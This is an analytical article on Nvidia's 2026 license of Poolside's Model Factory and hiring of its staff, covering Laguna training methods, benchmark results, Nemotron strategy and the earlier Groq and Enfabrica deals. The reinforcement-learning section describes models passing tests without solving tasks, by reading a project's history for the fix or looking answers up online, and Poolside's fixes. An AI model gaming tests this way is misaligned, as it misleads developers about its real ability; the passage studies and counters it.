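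The price also makes a deliberate squeeze less likely. A supplier that had squeezed a startup to get its technology cheaply would be unlikely to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive license, or to buy shares at the valuation other investors had balked at. Nvidia's roles as a shareholder and prospective lead investor probably mattered because they gave it reason to study Poolside's technology and finances closely. By the summer of 2026, it would have known that the company had good engineers but no large cluster for them to use.

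## What was licensed: the Model Factory and the Laguna models

Poolside wrote a lot about its engineering before the deal, so the public knows more about the licensed software than about the license. Its engineers published a series of posts on the Model Factory in 2025, and *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (Abadji, Abdin, Adams and colleagues, May 2026) describes most of the system's parts. These are the company's accounts of its own work, though they describe a fair number of failures.

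Poolside keeps all the Model Factory's programs in one codebase. Kant said in Latent Space's July 2026 podcast interview, *Inside the Model Factory*, that the system began with a handful of components and now has thousands. The table lists the main ones, several of which extend software that anyone can download for free.

| Component | What it automates | Free software it builds on |
|---|---|---|
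| Control plane | Launching jobs and recording what each one depended on | Dagster |
| Data pipelines | Cleaning, labeling and sorting raw data | Spark |
| Hive | Writing synthetic training data | None named |
| AutoMixer | Choosing how much of each kind of data to use | None named |
| Blender | Sending the mixed data to the chips during training | None named |
| Scheduler | Assigning jobs to chips | Kubernetes, FoundationDB |
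| Titan | Training the model | PyTorch, TorchTitan |
| Code execution platform | Running the programs that models write | None named |
| Atlas | Running models, finished or half-trained | vLLM |
| Evaluations | Testing the model during every training run | None named |

### One experiment from start to finish

Poolside chose the training data for its Laguna M.1 model by hand, with disappointing results. Training repeated some small, high-quality collections too many times, and other sources made up the wrong share of the total. For the next model, XS.2, Poolside used an experiment to choose the mixture.

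Poolside's data pipelines can process about 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. For M.1, fixed rules had discarded many untidy but useful web pages. For XS.2, the software removed only clear junk, about a quarter of the web samples, and ranked the rest by quality. According to Abadji and colleagues, this recovered roughly 34% of the high-quality documents that the old filters had rejected. Hive added synthetic text by having language models rewrite existing documents, for example by turning a math problem into code, while other models judged the output.

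**Choosing the mixture.** AutoMixer trained about 60 small models, each on a different mixture of more than 50 groups of data. From their test scores it estimated a function for each skill, such as coding or mathematics, that predicts the score from the mixture. It then searched for the mixture x with the highest value of

w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … − λD(x, x₀)

Here f₁ is the predicted score on the first skill and w₁ is the importance Poolside gave it. D measures how far x is from the handmade mixture x₀, and λ sets the penalty for that distance. Without the penalty, the search might put nearly everything into one or two sources. Each small model had about 0.5 billion parameters and trained on 60 billion tokens. By the usual rule that computation grows with parameters times tokens, all 60 models together needed at most 2% of the computation used for XS.2's main training.

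A researcher describes an experiment in a configuration file, and Poolside's scheduler finds chips for it. The earlier scheduler cleared whole machines to make room for an urgent job, and placing a job could take tens of minutes. The replacement stops only the jobs in the way and takes less than a minute. The speed matters because Poolside ran 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month, by Kant's estimate. Poolside wrote on its page *The Model Factory* that experiments which once took weeks to schedule now run in under an hour.

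Titan then trains the model while Blender streams data to it. Kant said that many developers still assemble a complete dataset and copy it to every machine before they start training. With Blender, researchers can change the data mixture by editing a few numbers, and training can begin while other software is still preparing some of the data.

**Recovering from failures.** Software stress-tests each machine before it joins a large training run. During the run, the software replaces machines that hang or drop out and restarts from the last saved copy of the model.

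A GPU that keeps running but gets its arithmetic wrong is harder to catch. Titan trains several copies of the model in parallel that should stay identical to the last bit, so it regularly compares short fingerprints of the copies. In one run, Poolside traced extremely large gradients (the numbers that determine each adjustment to the parameters) to a single faulty machine, which had caused only slight symptoms in earlier runs. Kant told Latent Space that no engineer had to get up at night during the Laguna S run. He said something usually breaks in the first six hours of a new run, often because someone got a setting wrong.

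**Testing the result.** Atlas tests the model while training continues. For coding tests, the code execution platform compiles and runs the code the model writes. Poolside compared AutoMixer's mixture with the handmade one on a model of 3 billion parameters. Scores rose by 39% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test that AutoMixer had not used to choose the mixture, and fell by 6.8% on ARC-C, a set of school science questions. Poolside accepted the lower science score because it wanted a coding model.

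Poolside adopted the mixture for XS.2 by changing the configuration it had used for M.1. About 31% of the final mixture was raw code, 25% synthetic and code-related text, 25% web pages and 9% mathematics. The control plane records every step, so an engineer can trace a piece of training data back to its source document. Kant said he could still reproduce runs from two years earlier.

XS.2 took five weeks from the start of training to release, not counting the earlier work on M.1 and on the data, so a newcomer could not expect to build a model that quickly. The short cycle makes it easier for Poolside to tell which changes help. It used to wait about six months between models, and by then it had changed too many things to tell which ones had helped.

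### Reinforcement learning from code execution

The code execution platform is also central to the trial-and-error stage of training. Poolside makes many of the practice tasks from commits, the recorded changes in public code projects. It gives the model the code from before a change and a description of the problem, but keeps the tests hidden. Before using a task, Poolside checks that the programmer's original solution passes the tests and that the unchanged code fails them. After this and other filters, about 236,000 commits yielded between 30,000 and 60,000 usable tasks.

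Suppose an online shop shows ten items per page and calculates the number of pages by dividing the item count by ten and rounding down. With 101 items it produces 10 pages, and the last item never appears. A programmer fixes this bug and adds two tests, which check that 101 items give 11 pages and that 100 items give 10.

The model makes four attempts, each in its own container (an isolated workspace on a server). The first attempt rounds up and passes. The second always adds a page, which is right for 101 items but wrong for 100, so it fails. The third also rounds up, after some extra checking. The fourth contains a badly formatted command, so it receives a small penalty.

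| Attempt | Tokens written | Reward | Average reward of the others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds up | 2,000 | 1 | 0.49 | +0.51 |
| Always adds a page | 3,000 | 0 | 0.84 | −0.84 |
| Rounds up after checking | 4,000 | 1 | 0.32 | +0.68 |
| Bad command | 1,000 | −0.1 | 0.67 | −0.77 |

The rewards follow Poolside's published rules, and the token counts are invented. The average gives longer attempts more weight. For the first attempt, it is (3,000 × 0 + 4,000 × 1 − 1,000 × 0.1) ÷ 8,000, or 0.49. Subtracting that from the attempt's reward of 1 gives an advantage of 0.51. Titan then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

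If all four attempts had passed, or all four had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Poolside therefore dropped tasks that an earlier version of the model always or never solved. It chose among the rest in proportion to how often the model failed, so a task with a 25% success rate came up three times as often as one with 75%.

Poolside also penalized attempts that ended after too few steps, because the model often stopped before checking its solution. Attempts that ran out of time received no reward.

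This method rewards a model for passing the tests, which it can sometimes do without solving the problem. Abadji and colleagues found such loopholes in all four public benchmarks they used. In some tasks the project's history still contained the correct fix, and in others a model could look up the answer on the web. Poolside removed the history, then reviewed its own results with a judge model and by hand, and found no significant cheating. For its next model it also blocked some network access during training.

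### The Laguna models

All the Laguna models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model uses only some of its parameters to process each token. XS.2, for instance, sends each token to 8 of 256 small networks, called experts, and to one more that handles every token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation the model needs, while the total determines how much memory it takes up.

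| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XS.2 | April 2026 | 33 billion | 3 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| M.1 | April 2026, weights in June | 226 billion | 23 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| XS 2.1 | July 2, 2026 | 33 billion | 3 billion | OpenMDW-1.1 |
| S 2.1 | July 21, 2026 | 118 billion | 8 billion | OpenMDW-1.1 |

The June date for M.1's weights comes from the website labindex. The date for XS 2.1 comes from *Laguna XS 2.1*, an Nvidia page offering the model to developers. OpenMDW is the Linux Foundation's license for AI models, as The Next Web noted. Both licenses let people change the models and use them commercially.

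Poolside trained XS.2 and M.1 on more than 30 trillion tokens each, drawn from a pool of about 27 trillion unique tokens. It used the same data for the main training of S 2.1 as for that of XS 2.1.

In April, the Laguna models were respectable but not the best of their size. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in software projects, and Terminal-Bench tests it on longer tasks at a computer's command line. The scores below, reported by Abadji and colleagues, are percentages of tasks solved.

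| Open-weight model, spring 2026 | Total parameters | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna XS.2 | 33 billion | 69.9 | 57.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 35 billion | 73.4 | 67.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 52.0 | 51.7 | 42.9 |
| Laguna M.1 | 226 billion | 74.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 284 billion | 79.0 | 73.3 | 56.9 |

Alibaba's Qwen3.6 beat XS.2 on all three tests with the same number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V4 Flash beat M.1 on all three with little more than half as many active parameters as M.1. Poolside called its models "competitive", which is fair, but an investor could reasonably have wanted better results.

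S 2.1 was much stronger for its size. On July 21, Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) compared it with these open-weight models, among others. The DeepSWE benchmark consists of longer programming tasks on which it is hard to score with a partial solution.

| Open-weight model, July 2026 | Total parameters | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 billion | 78.5 | 70.2 | 40.4 |
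| Tencent Hy3 | 295 billion | 75.8 | 71.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | 1.6 trillion | 76.2 | 64.0 | 9.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 753 billion | – | – | 44.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | – | 88.3 | 69.0 |

It also beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and scored 56.4% on Terminal-Bench. The best closed model on that test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 88.8%.

Poolside ran its own model in its own agent harness, the software that connects a model to a computer, and took its rivals' scores from published results. Small differences are therefore unreliable. But Poolside used the highest published score for most rival results, and it released the full record of every run so others can check for cheating. Test conditions alone can't easily explain a 14-point lead over a model more than four times as large.

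The high scores also take a lot of computation. S 2.1 scored 40.4% on DeepSWE with extended reasoning and 16.5% without it. With extended reasoning on, the model wrote about 249,000 tokens per task, two and a half times as many as with it off.

Kant attributed S 2.1's improvement entirely to the later stages of training, which made the model more persistent and more careful to check its work. The evidence that they explain all of it is weak. XS 2.1 had the same main training data and scored only 0.3% on DeepSWE, but it differs from S 2.1 in later training and is also less than a third the size, so comparing the two models doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

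Air Street Press reported that, by Poolside's count, S 2.1 processed 450 billion tokens in its first week, four times as many as the April models processed in theirs.

Poolside began training a much larger Laguna M on July 14 and expected the run to last 39 days. On that schedule it would have ended around August 22, two days after news of the Nvidia deal broke. It is unclear whether Poolside finished or released the model.

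### The people who built it

In a July 15 interview with Latent Space, Kant first put the technical staff at fewer than 70 researchers and another 35 engineers. He later gave a total of fewer than 115, of whom fewer than 70 had built S 2.1, and called it a broad count because it included him.

Nvidia made 109 job offers about a month later. Kant is staying at Poolside, so his larger count leaves at most 113 other technical staff. If every offer went to one of them, no more than four were left out. By his smaller count, there were more offers than technical staff. The numbers may not match exactly, because Poolside was hiring in July and some offers may have gone to people who worked with customers. Still, Nvidia must have tried to hire nearly everyone who could run the Model Factory.

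The May technical report by Abadji and colleagues supports numbers of this size. It lists 84 people under research and engineering, including Kant, and marks eight of them as having left. It lists another 12, including Warner and Garcia, under partnerships and delivery.

### What the software is worth without them

Kant gave perhaps the best argument that the software is worth little by itself. He compared the Model Factory to Foxconn, the company that assembles iPhones. He said someone who had been there from the early days could rebuild it, because they had seen every decision that shaped it, but an outsider who walked in today would have "no chance". A licensee that receives thousands of components without the people who built them is in much the same position.

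But Poolside designed the system partly to avoid this problem. The code and the control plane's records show which experiments its researchers ran, with what settings and what results. A researcher from outside the core team ran some of XS.2's later training without needing to coordinate with anyone. Kant also said that an engineer who had been building Poolside's agents became a productive reinforcement learning researcher in about six months. These examples are encouraging, but both people worked at Poolside and could ask a colleague when they didn't understand something. The records also cover what Poolside did more fully than why it rejected the alternatives.

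The software will also become outdated without people to maintain it. Poolside tuned Titan closely to the H200, for example by reserving 8 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data between experts. Nvidia's newer chips have a different design, so engineers would have to redo some of this work. Kant said every new generation of hardware brings new problems.

Much of the Model Factory was never secret or exclusive. Poolside built Titan from TorchTitan, a free training library, making more than 2,200 changes to it. Poolside also published its reward rules, its training formula and its method for choosing data. Beyond that, a licensee gets a working version with the parts already connected, and possibly the experiment records and training tasks. The reports on the deal do not establish whether the license covers the records or the tasks. Poolside bought some of the tasks from outside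 vendors and may not have the right to pass them on.

Building something similar would also cost much less than $6 billion. Poolside's known funding before the deal was about a tenth of that, so a buyer with $6 billion could hire its own team and build its own version. The buyer would lose time, since Poolside took about three years, and it might fail. But these figures suggest that Nvidia paid mainly for speed and for the people who came with the software, or that it paid too much.

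A second licensee would be in a weaker position than Nvidia. It would get the code as Poolside left it and whatever help the remaining staff could give, but not the engineers who went to Nvidia or, unless the contract provides for it, the improvements they make there. It would also need thousands of chips to make much use of the system. A company with chips but no experienced team would gain the most from a ready-made factory but find it hardest to run. An established AI lab could run it, but already has its own. Poolside can probably sell more licenses, but another buyer is unlikely to pay close to what Nvidia did.

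AI agents could change this. Poolside already used them to design experiments, launch training runs and find faults, and an agent can read all the code and its history much faster than a new employee could. That would make the software more useful to someone who doesn't employ its authors, and it would also make a replacement cheaper to write.

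## What Nvidia wants the technology and staff for

Nvidia plans to have Poolside's engineers work on Nemotron, its family of open-weight models. *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (권, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 100 of them would join the project. Nvidia gives the Nemotron models away, so they would have to bring in money some other way for it to earn back the $6 billion fee.

### The Nemotron models

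Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, in June 2024. Despite its name, it is older than Nemotron 3 and separate from the Nemotron 4 family that Nvidia announced in December 2026. According to noze's *Nemotron*, Nvidia presented the 2024 model mainly as a tool for generating synthetic training data.

The current series began when NVIDIA (2025) announced Nemotron 3 in three sizes: Nano, Super and Ultra. The table lists the main language models. Its entries come from NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet updated in August 2026, except the one for Bolt, which comes from a copy published by another company, Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*.

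| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 30 billion | 3 billion | Narrow tasks, such as debugging |
| Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion | Agents that reason and use tools |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | Planning long jobs |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | 30 billion | 3 billion | Fast, routine steps |
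| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | By mid-October 2026 | 74 billion | 9 billion | Text and images |

Nvidia also publishes much of what it used to make the models, which Poolside did not do for Laguna. By August it had released more than 10 trillion tokens of training data, about 2 million reinforcement learning tasks and its training recipes. Ultra and the 3.5 models have the same permissive license as Poolside's July models.

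Nvidia designs Nemotron for agents that work for hours and call a model thousands of times. Most of those calls are routine, so Nvidia argues that speed and cost per call matter more than the highest score. A large model can plan the job while a small one carries out the steps.

Long jobs also produce long records, which take a lot of computation to read. In a standard language model, a mechanism called attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Nemotron uses Mamba-2 layers for most of this work, which carry forward a fixed-size summary, so doubling the text only doubles the work. The summary can lose an important fact, so Nvidia keeps some attention layers to find such facts. The main models can take in up to a million tokens at once.

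### How Nemotron compares with Chinese models

Nemotron is fast, but the best Chinese open-weight models are better at coding. On Terminal-Bench in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored about 32 points higher than Nemotron 3 Ultra. On SWE-bench Verified, NVIDIA reported between 65% and 70.4% for Ultra, depending on the agent harness. DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 both scored higher in Poolside's comparison, and Qwen3.6 has about a sixteenth as many parameters as Ultra. The harnesses differ, so a gap of a few points means little, but a model of Ultra's size should be well ahead of Qwen3.6.

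Nemotron does better on other measures. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article on the release of Nemotron 3 Super, rated it the fastest model in its size class and the first leading open-weight model from the United States since Meta's Llama 4. On RULER, which tests how well models find and use information in long texts, Ultra scored 95% at a length of a million tokens. Nvidia says the open models it was compared with stop at 256,000 tokens.

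People use the Nemotron models, but it is hard to tell how much. Nvidia counted about 19 million downloads in 30 days, but automated systems often download the same model repeatedly. Nvidia's hosting service handled about 137 million calls to the four main models over a similar period. If each task took a thousand calls, that would be only 137,000 tasks, though this excludes calls to Nemotron models hosted by other companies.

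The comparison with Laguna probably best explains the job offers. Poolside's small team had beaten Ultra on Terminal-Bench with a model about a fifth the size. Nvidia had far more chips and money, but its largest model was worse at the kind of work it was meant for.

Nvidia's interest in the Model Factory is harder to explain, because the company already had NeMo, an open set of tools for preparing data and for training and testing models, which covers many of the same jobs. Developers have to assemble NeMo's tools themselves, whereas Poolside had spent three years connecting its system and automating experiments. Nvidia may have wanted that automation. It may also have wanted the engineers to keep using the software they knew, which they would have had to leave behind without a license.

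Nvidia regularly publishes its methods, which could cause friction with Poolside. A software license does not ordinarily include permission to publish the software, and Poolside would find it harder to sell the Model Factory to others if Nvidia released a close equivalent. The reports on the deal do not establish what Nvidia may publish.

### The coalition and Nemotron 4

In March 2026 Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition with other AI companies, including the French developer Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and the search company Perplexity. 권 reported that the members share data, expertise and computing power. According to Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents*, they also contribute training environments and tests. Together they are developing a model on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's computing service, and Nvidia will build the Nemotron 4 family on that model. Members such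 as Mistral that sell their own models are helping to make a free competitor, but they get a strong base model without paying for all of the training.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also argued publicly for open models. In July he organized an open letter on the subject and, 권 reported, said that the spread of an open ecosystem would decide American leadership in AI. That may be true, but Huang had a large commercial interest in saying it.

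Nine days before news of the Poolside deal, The Information reported that Nvidia was developing Nemotron 4 to challenge the best open models. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of that report. At a trillion parameters, the model would be nearly twice as large as Ultra but smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max or Kimi K3.

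Huang resigned on November 12, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*. Nvidia announced the Nemotron 4 family less than three weeks later, so the program has continued without him. The first model, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027. 杨 (2026) reports in *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型* that a larger Ultra and a cheaper Lightning will follow. The trillion-parameter model is presumably Ultra.

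Nvidia promised that Super would generate tokens five times faster, with "frontier accuracy" on coding and office work. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models*, interpreted this as five times faster than earlier Nemotron models, while 杨 wrote that it would be up to five times faster. Nobody outside Nvidia can check either version until the model is released.

Faster token generation would suit Poolside's way of building models, because Laguna S 2.1 got its best scores by reasoning at great length, which is slow and expensive. The same reasoning would cost much less on a model that generates tokens several times faster.

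### What Nvidia is spending

In its August 10-Q, Nvidia listed $29 billion in commitments to buy cloud services that support its open models and driving software. Nvidia rents this capacity because it does not own a cloud, as finance chief Colette Kress told analysts. The Poolside license fee is about a fifth of the $29 billion.

At the August price for B300 chips, $29 billion would cover a year's rent on ten clusters the size of the one Poolside lost. Nvidia probably pays less, but some of the capacity goes to driving software, so $29 billion overstates what Nvidia has set aside for Nemotron. Still, the amount shows that Poolside's engineers would no longer be short of chips.

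Nvidia has put even more money into companies that sell closed models. Kress put the company's investments in the leading AI labs at nearly $50 billion during NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), six days after news of the Poolside deal.

### How a free model can make money for Nvidia

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to review its loan contracts but will not send them to an outside company. If the model is free, the bank can spend its whole budget on hardware and staff. It needs chips to adjust the model to its documents, and more to run the agent all day. Huang told analysts that an agent needs perhaps 15 to 100 times as much computation as a person using AI directly. He also said that nearly all open models run on Nvidia chips. If he is right, much of the bank's money goes to Nvidia, directly or through a cloud company that bought the chips.

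Constellation Research's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 3 open models to enable multi-agent systems* (2025) similarly argued that Nvidia does not have to earn money from its models because it earns money from GPUs. A company like Poolside had no chip sales to rely on.

The extra sales needed to cover the fee are small by Nvidia's standards. Kress expected Nvidia to keep about 72 cents of each dollar of revenue next year after the cost of its products. At that margin, $8.3 billion in additional sales would pay for the $6 billion license. That is about a week's worth of data center sales, which totaled $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October. Covering the $29 billion in cloud commitments as well would take about $49 billion in sales, or six weeks' worth, not counting salaries.

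But Nvidia can't make all the chips its customers want. Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling next year, while supply would allow growth of about 70%. She expected the shortage to last at least until the end of Nvidia's 2028 fiscal year, in January 2028. Until then, if a bank finds a use for Nemotron and needs chips to run it, its order would mostly add to the backlog. Nvidia might be able to charge more, but it can't sell many more chips, so most of the return on Poolside would have to come later.

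It is also unclear how much Nemotron adds to the total use of AI. Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek are free too, and Kress listed all three among the models that run on Nvidia's hardware. If the bank would otherwise have run Qwen on the same chips, Nvidia gains nothing when the bank switches to Nemotron. Nvidia gains from customers that would not use a Chinese model, such as the defense contractors and government agencies that Poolside sold to. Constellation Research noted that Meta had left a gap in the American supply of open models by not updating Llama.

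Nemotron could also protect Nvidia's existing business. Because of political uncertainty, Nvidia's forecast includes no revenue from chips for Chinese data centers. The same uncertainty gives Chinese developers good reason to adapt their models to Chinese chips. If companies elsewhere came to depend on those models, they might find Chinese chips attractive too. A strong open model of its own would then be useful to Nvidia. This seems a better reason to pay for Poolside's help than the extra sales alone, though it depends on Nemotron catching up.

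### Competition with OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic buy huge numbers of Nvidia chips, directly or through cloud companies, and sell access to closed models. A free model that did the same work would force them to cut prices. Nvidia would suffer too, because it owns shares in the leading labs and has promised to support some of their data center financing. Kress expected the labs receiving this financing support to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year.

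Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, asked Huang about this on the August call. Huang replied that the world would need both kinds of model, that both were growing quickly, and that he was very happy so long as models succeeded. He thought companies should rent general intelligence where they could, and said he encouraged Nvidia's own employees to do so. Companies would still need open models to build specialized systems from their private data.

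Open and closed models can complement each other in many uses. A hospital, for example, might rent a closed model for office work and train an open one on its own records. This argument is less convincing for coding, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents, Nvidia is designing Nemotron 4 for coding, and the Poolside engineers specialize in it. The closer Nvidia's models come to matching the closed ones, the less the two kinds will complement each other.

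Nemotron poses little threat to the labs for now. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led Ultra by more than 30 points on Terminal-Bench. The chip shortage also protects Nvidia. Kress said that computing power, rather than customer demand, was limiting the labs' growth, so a lab that lost some customers to Nemotron could probably use the chips for others. That would change if chip supply caught up with demand.

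The labs have been moving away from Nvidia for other reasons. Vivek Arya of Bank of America pointed out on the same call that OpenAI and Anthropic were designing their own chips, and OpenAI had just been promoting one called Jalapeño. Huang answered that many such chips only run finished models, and only for one cloud or service, while Nvidia's also handle data preparation and training and are available in every cloud. He expected the labs to remain customers for a very long time. However, running finished models for more than a billion users is a large part of the labs' work, so Nvidia could still lose a lot of sales to a chip that did only that.

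This gives Nvidia another reason to support open models. Few companies outside the largest cloud providers and labs can design a chip. Nvidia's sales to smaller cloud companies, other businesses and governments came to $40 billion in the July quarter, up 25% from the previous quarter, while sales to the largest cloud companies grew 13%. Many of these smaller cloud companies, businesses and governments cannot build a model from scratch either, and a good free one would help Nvidia sell them more hardware.

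### Open models on other companies' chips

Nvidia cannot make people run Nemotron on Nvidia hardware, because Nemotron's license lets anyone adapt the models to another chip. Amazon agreed in August to offer Nemotron to its cloud customers and to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs, but it also designs its own AI chips and could move the models to them if that became cheaper.

Huang replied that Nvidia's chips are already everywhere, from desktop computers to data centers, and that developers know CUDA. This is an advantage, but it comes from the existing software and hardware, which benefit Qwen or DeepSeek as much as Nemotron.

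Nvidia can tailor a model it designs itself to its own chips. It trained Nemotron Super and Ultra in NVFP4, a format that stores most parameters in about four bits each rather than the usual 16. Ultra takes up roughly 300 gigabytes in that format, compared with about 1,100 for the 16-bit version Nvidia also publishes, which other chips can run. A competitor could convert the model to its own compact format, with some work and perhaps some loss of accuracy. Nemotron is therefore free to use anywhere but cheapest to use on Nvidia's chips, which is about as much of an advantage as Nvidia can get from an open license.

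In December Nvidia urged companies to run models on their own hardware, under the slogan "own your own intelligence". *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) noted that the price of renting GPUs in the cloud had recently fallen in Asia. A company that buys its own Nvidia machines has already paid for them, so it has less reason to look for cheaper chips.

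### What the Poolside staff have done since August

Nvidia originally planned to put the engineers who accepted its offers on Nemotron, but it is unclear what they have worked on since. Nvidia has released several models since the deal. Bolt came out within about two months, and in November Nvidia introduced a set of scientific tools that use another new model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. It is also unclear whether Nvidia has credited Poolside's people or the Model Factory for either model. Bolt probably came too soon for them to have shaped much of it.

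Poolside's engineers had more time to contribute to Nemotron 4, which was due in early 2027. Nvidia and its partners had planned the shared base model by June and were developing the family by August 11, so they had probably settled much of the design before anyone arrived from Poolside. But they could still change the later stages of training. Kant credited those stages for Laguna S 2.1's improvement, and Poolside once took a model from the start of training to release in five weeks. Engineers who joined in the autumn could easily have affected Nemotron 4.

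In its December announcement, Nvidia credited the Nemotron Coalition with contributing data and expertise to Nemotron 4. The partners it named include Mistral, Perplexity, Databricks and several security companies, but not Poolside. Poolside's absence is weak evidence about the engineers' role, because they would now be Nvidia employees and companies rarely name employees in a press release. In the same announcement, Nvidia used the name Kumo for a line of its products, about six months after taking over that startup. It could hardly do the same with Poolside's name, which still belongs to an independent company. A technical report on Nemotron 4 that lists contributors would be better evidence.

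## Nvidia's earlier deals with Enfabrica and Groq

Before Poolside, Nvidia had made at least two deals of the same kind, with the hardware startups Enfabrica and Groq. The Groq deal is the more useful comparison because Nvidia signed it eight months before news of the Poolside deal. Nvidia has therefore had time to build a product from the license and publish its accounts, and Groq has had time to show what it could do without its leaders.

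### Enfabrica

Enfabrica developed systems for connecting large numbers of AI chips. The chips in a big cluster constantly exchange results and sit idle while they wait for data, so better connections can raise the cluster's output. In September 2025 Nvidia licensed Enfabrica's technology and hired its chief executive and other staff. CNBC reported that the deal cost more than $900 million. Warren and Blumenthal cited the CNBC article in their March 2026 letter to Nvidia about Groq.

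The Enfabrica deal is hard to trace after that. Nvidia's cash flow statement for the year lists Groq on a separate line but does not name Enfabrica.

### What Nvidia licensed from Groq

Groq started designing AI chips in 2016, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding* (2026). Its chip, the language processing unit (LPU), is made for inference, which means running models that have already been trained. Nvidia had about 90% of the market for high-end data center GPUs but faced more competition in inference. Groq advertised its chips as up to 10 times more energy-efficient than GPUs for running language models, and one of its investors said in 2024 that customers found the chips much faster and cheaper than anything from Nvidia. Groq and the investor both had an interest in making these claims, but Groq was at least a plausible competitor.

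On December 24, 2025, Groq announced that it had given Nvidia a non-exclusive license to its inference technology. CNBC put the price at about $20 billion, which made the deal Nvidia's largest by far. Groq's founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, moved to Nvidia, as did its president, Sunny Madra, and other employees. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* mentions "certain Groq employees" but gives no number. Nvidia did not take over Groq's shares, customer contracts or existing products.

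### From license to product

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. Reading them often takes longer than the arithmetic. A GPU keeps most of the parameters in separate memory chips next to the processor, while an LPU keeps them in SRAM, a faster kind of memory inside the processor.

SRAM takes up a lot of space, so each chip can hold only a little. Nvidia's version of the LPU has 500 megabytes, according to *推理芯片初创公司Groq融资6.5亿美元，加速云平台扩张* (2026), from the Chinese trade site CBINEWS. Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 has 118 billion parameters, which would fill 59 gigabytes at four bits each, so just holding the model would take 118 of these chips.

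A model spread over so many chips depends heavily on the connections between them. Each of Nvidia's LPUs has 92 links, each carrying 112 gigabits per second, for a total of about 1.3 terabytes per second in each direction. The chips also have to stay synchronized. A quartz crystal sets the pace of each chip, and if the crystals drift apart, data moves more slowly and the model takes longer to respond. CBINEWS reported that Nvidia's version of the LPU corrects this drift automatically.

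Nvidia sells LPUs, which are good at answering each user quickly, to work alongside its GPUs, which are good at serving many users at once. Nvidia's *GTC26 SanJose Highlights*, a summary of its March 2026 conference, says that reasoning and token generation now run on different kinds of chip, coordinated by software called Dynamo.

Nvidia announced a processor with Groq's technology on March 16, 2026, less than 12 weeks after licensing it. On August 26, finance chief Colette Kress told analysts on Nvidia's earnings call that Groq 3 LPX, a full rack of the chips, was in full production. She said it generated tokens nearly four times as fast as the next best alternative in a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. She expected Nvidia to ship it in volume by late October, first to the cloud company Nebius. It is unclear whether Nvidia met that schedule.

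Designing a new chip usually takes years, so Groq had probably done most of the work before the deal with Nvidia. The license was valuable in itself because it gave Nvidia a design close to a finished product. Nvidia can't sell the Model Factory in the same way, so it has to recoup the cost of the Poolside license indirectly.

### How Nvidia recorded the deal

Nvidia booked most of the Groq payment as goodwill, as its later balance sheets suggested and its annual report confirms. It recorded two assets from the deal, with a combined value of $16.9 billion.

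| Asset | Value | Share | Effect on later profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed technology | $2.5 billion | 15% | An expense of about $500 million a year for five years |
| Goodwill | $14.4 billion | 85% | None, unless Nvidia later decides it has lost value |

The Groq deal added almost three times as much goodwill as Nvidia had on its books from all its earlier acquisitions at the start of that fiscal year. Nvidia attributed the Groq goodwill mainly to the workforce and to future development of the licensed technology.

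Nvidia valued Groq's technology at what it would cost to recreate, which can be much less than a good design is worth to its owner because it leaves out the profits the design will bring in. A low value for the technology leaves more of the price as goodwill, which would also include any amount by which Nvidia overpaid. The $14.4 billion in the table is therefore not a measure of what Groq's people were worth.

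The fact that Nvidia recorded goodwill is more informative than the amount, because a company records goodwill only when it acquires what accountants call a business. Nvidia says in its annual report that it first checks whether substantially all of the value it acquired is in one asset or a group of similar assets. If so, it treats the deal as an asset purchase and records no goodwill. Accountants usually take "substantially all" to mean about 90%, and Groq's technology made up 15% of the value. Nvidia had also hired the people who designed the chip, and it treated the deal as the acquisition of a business.

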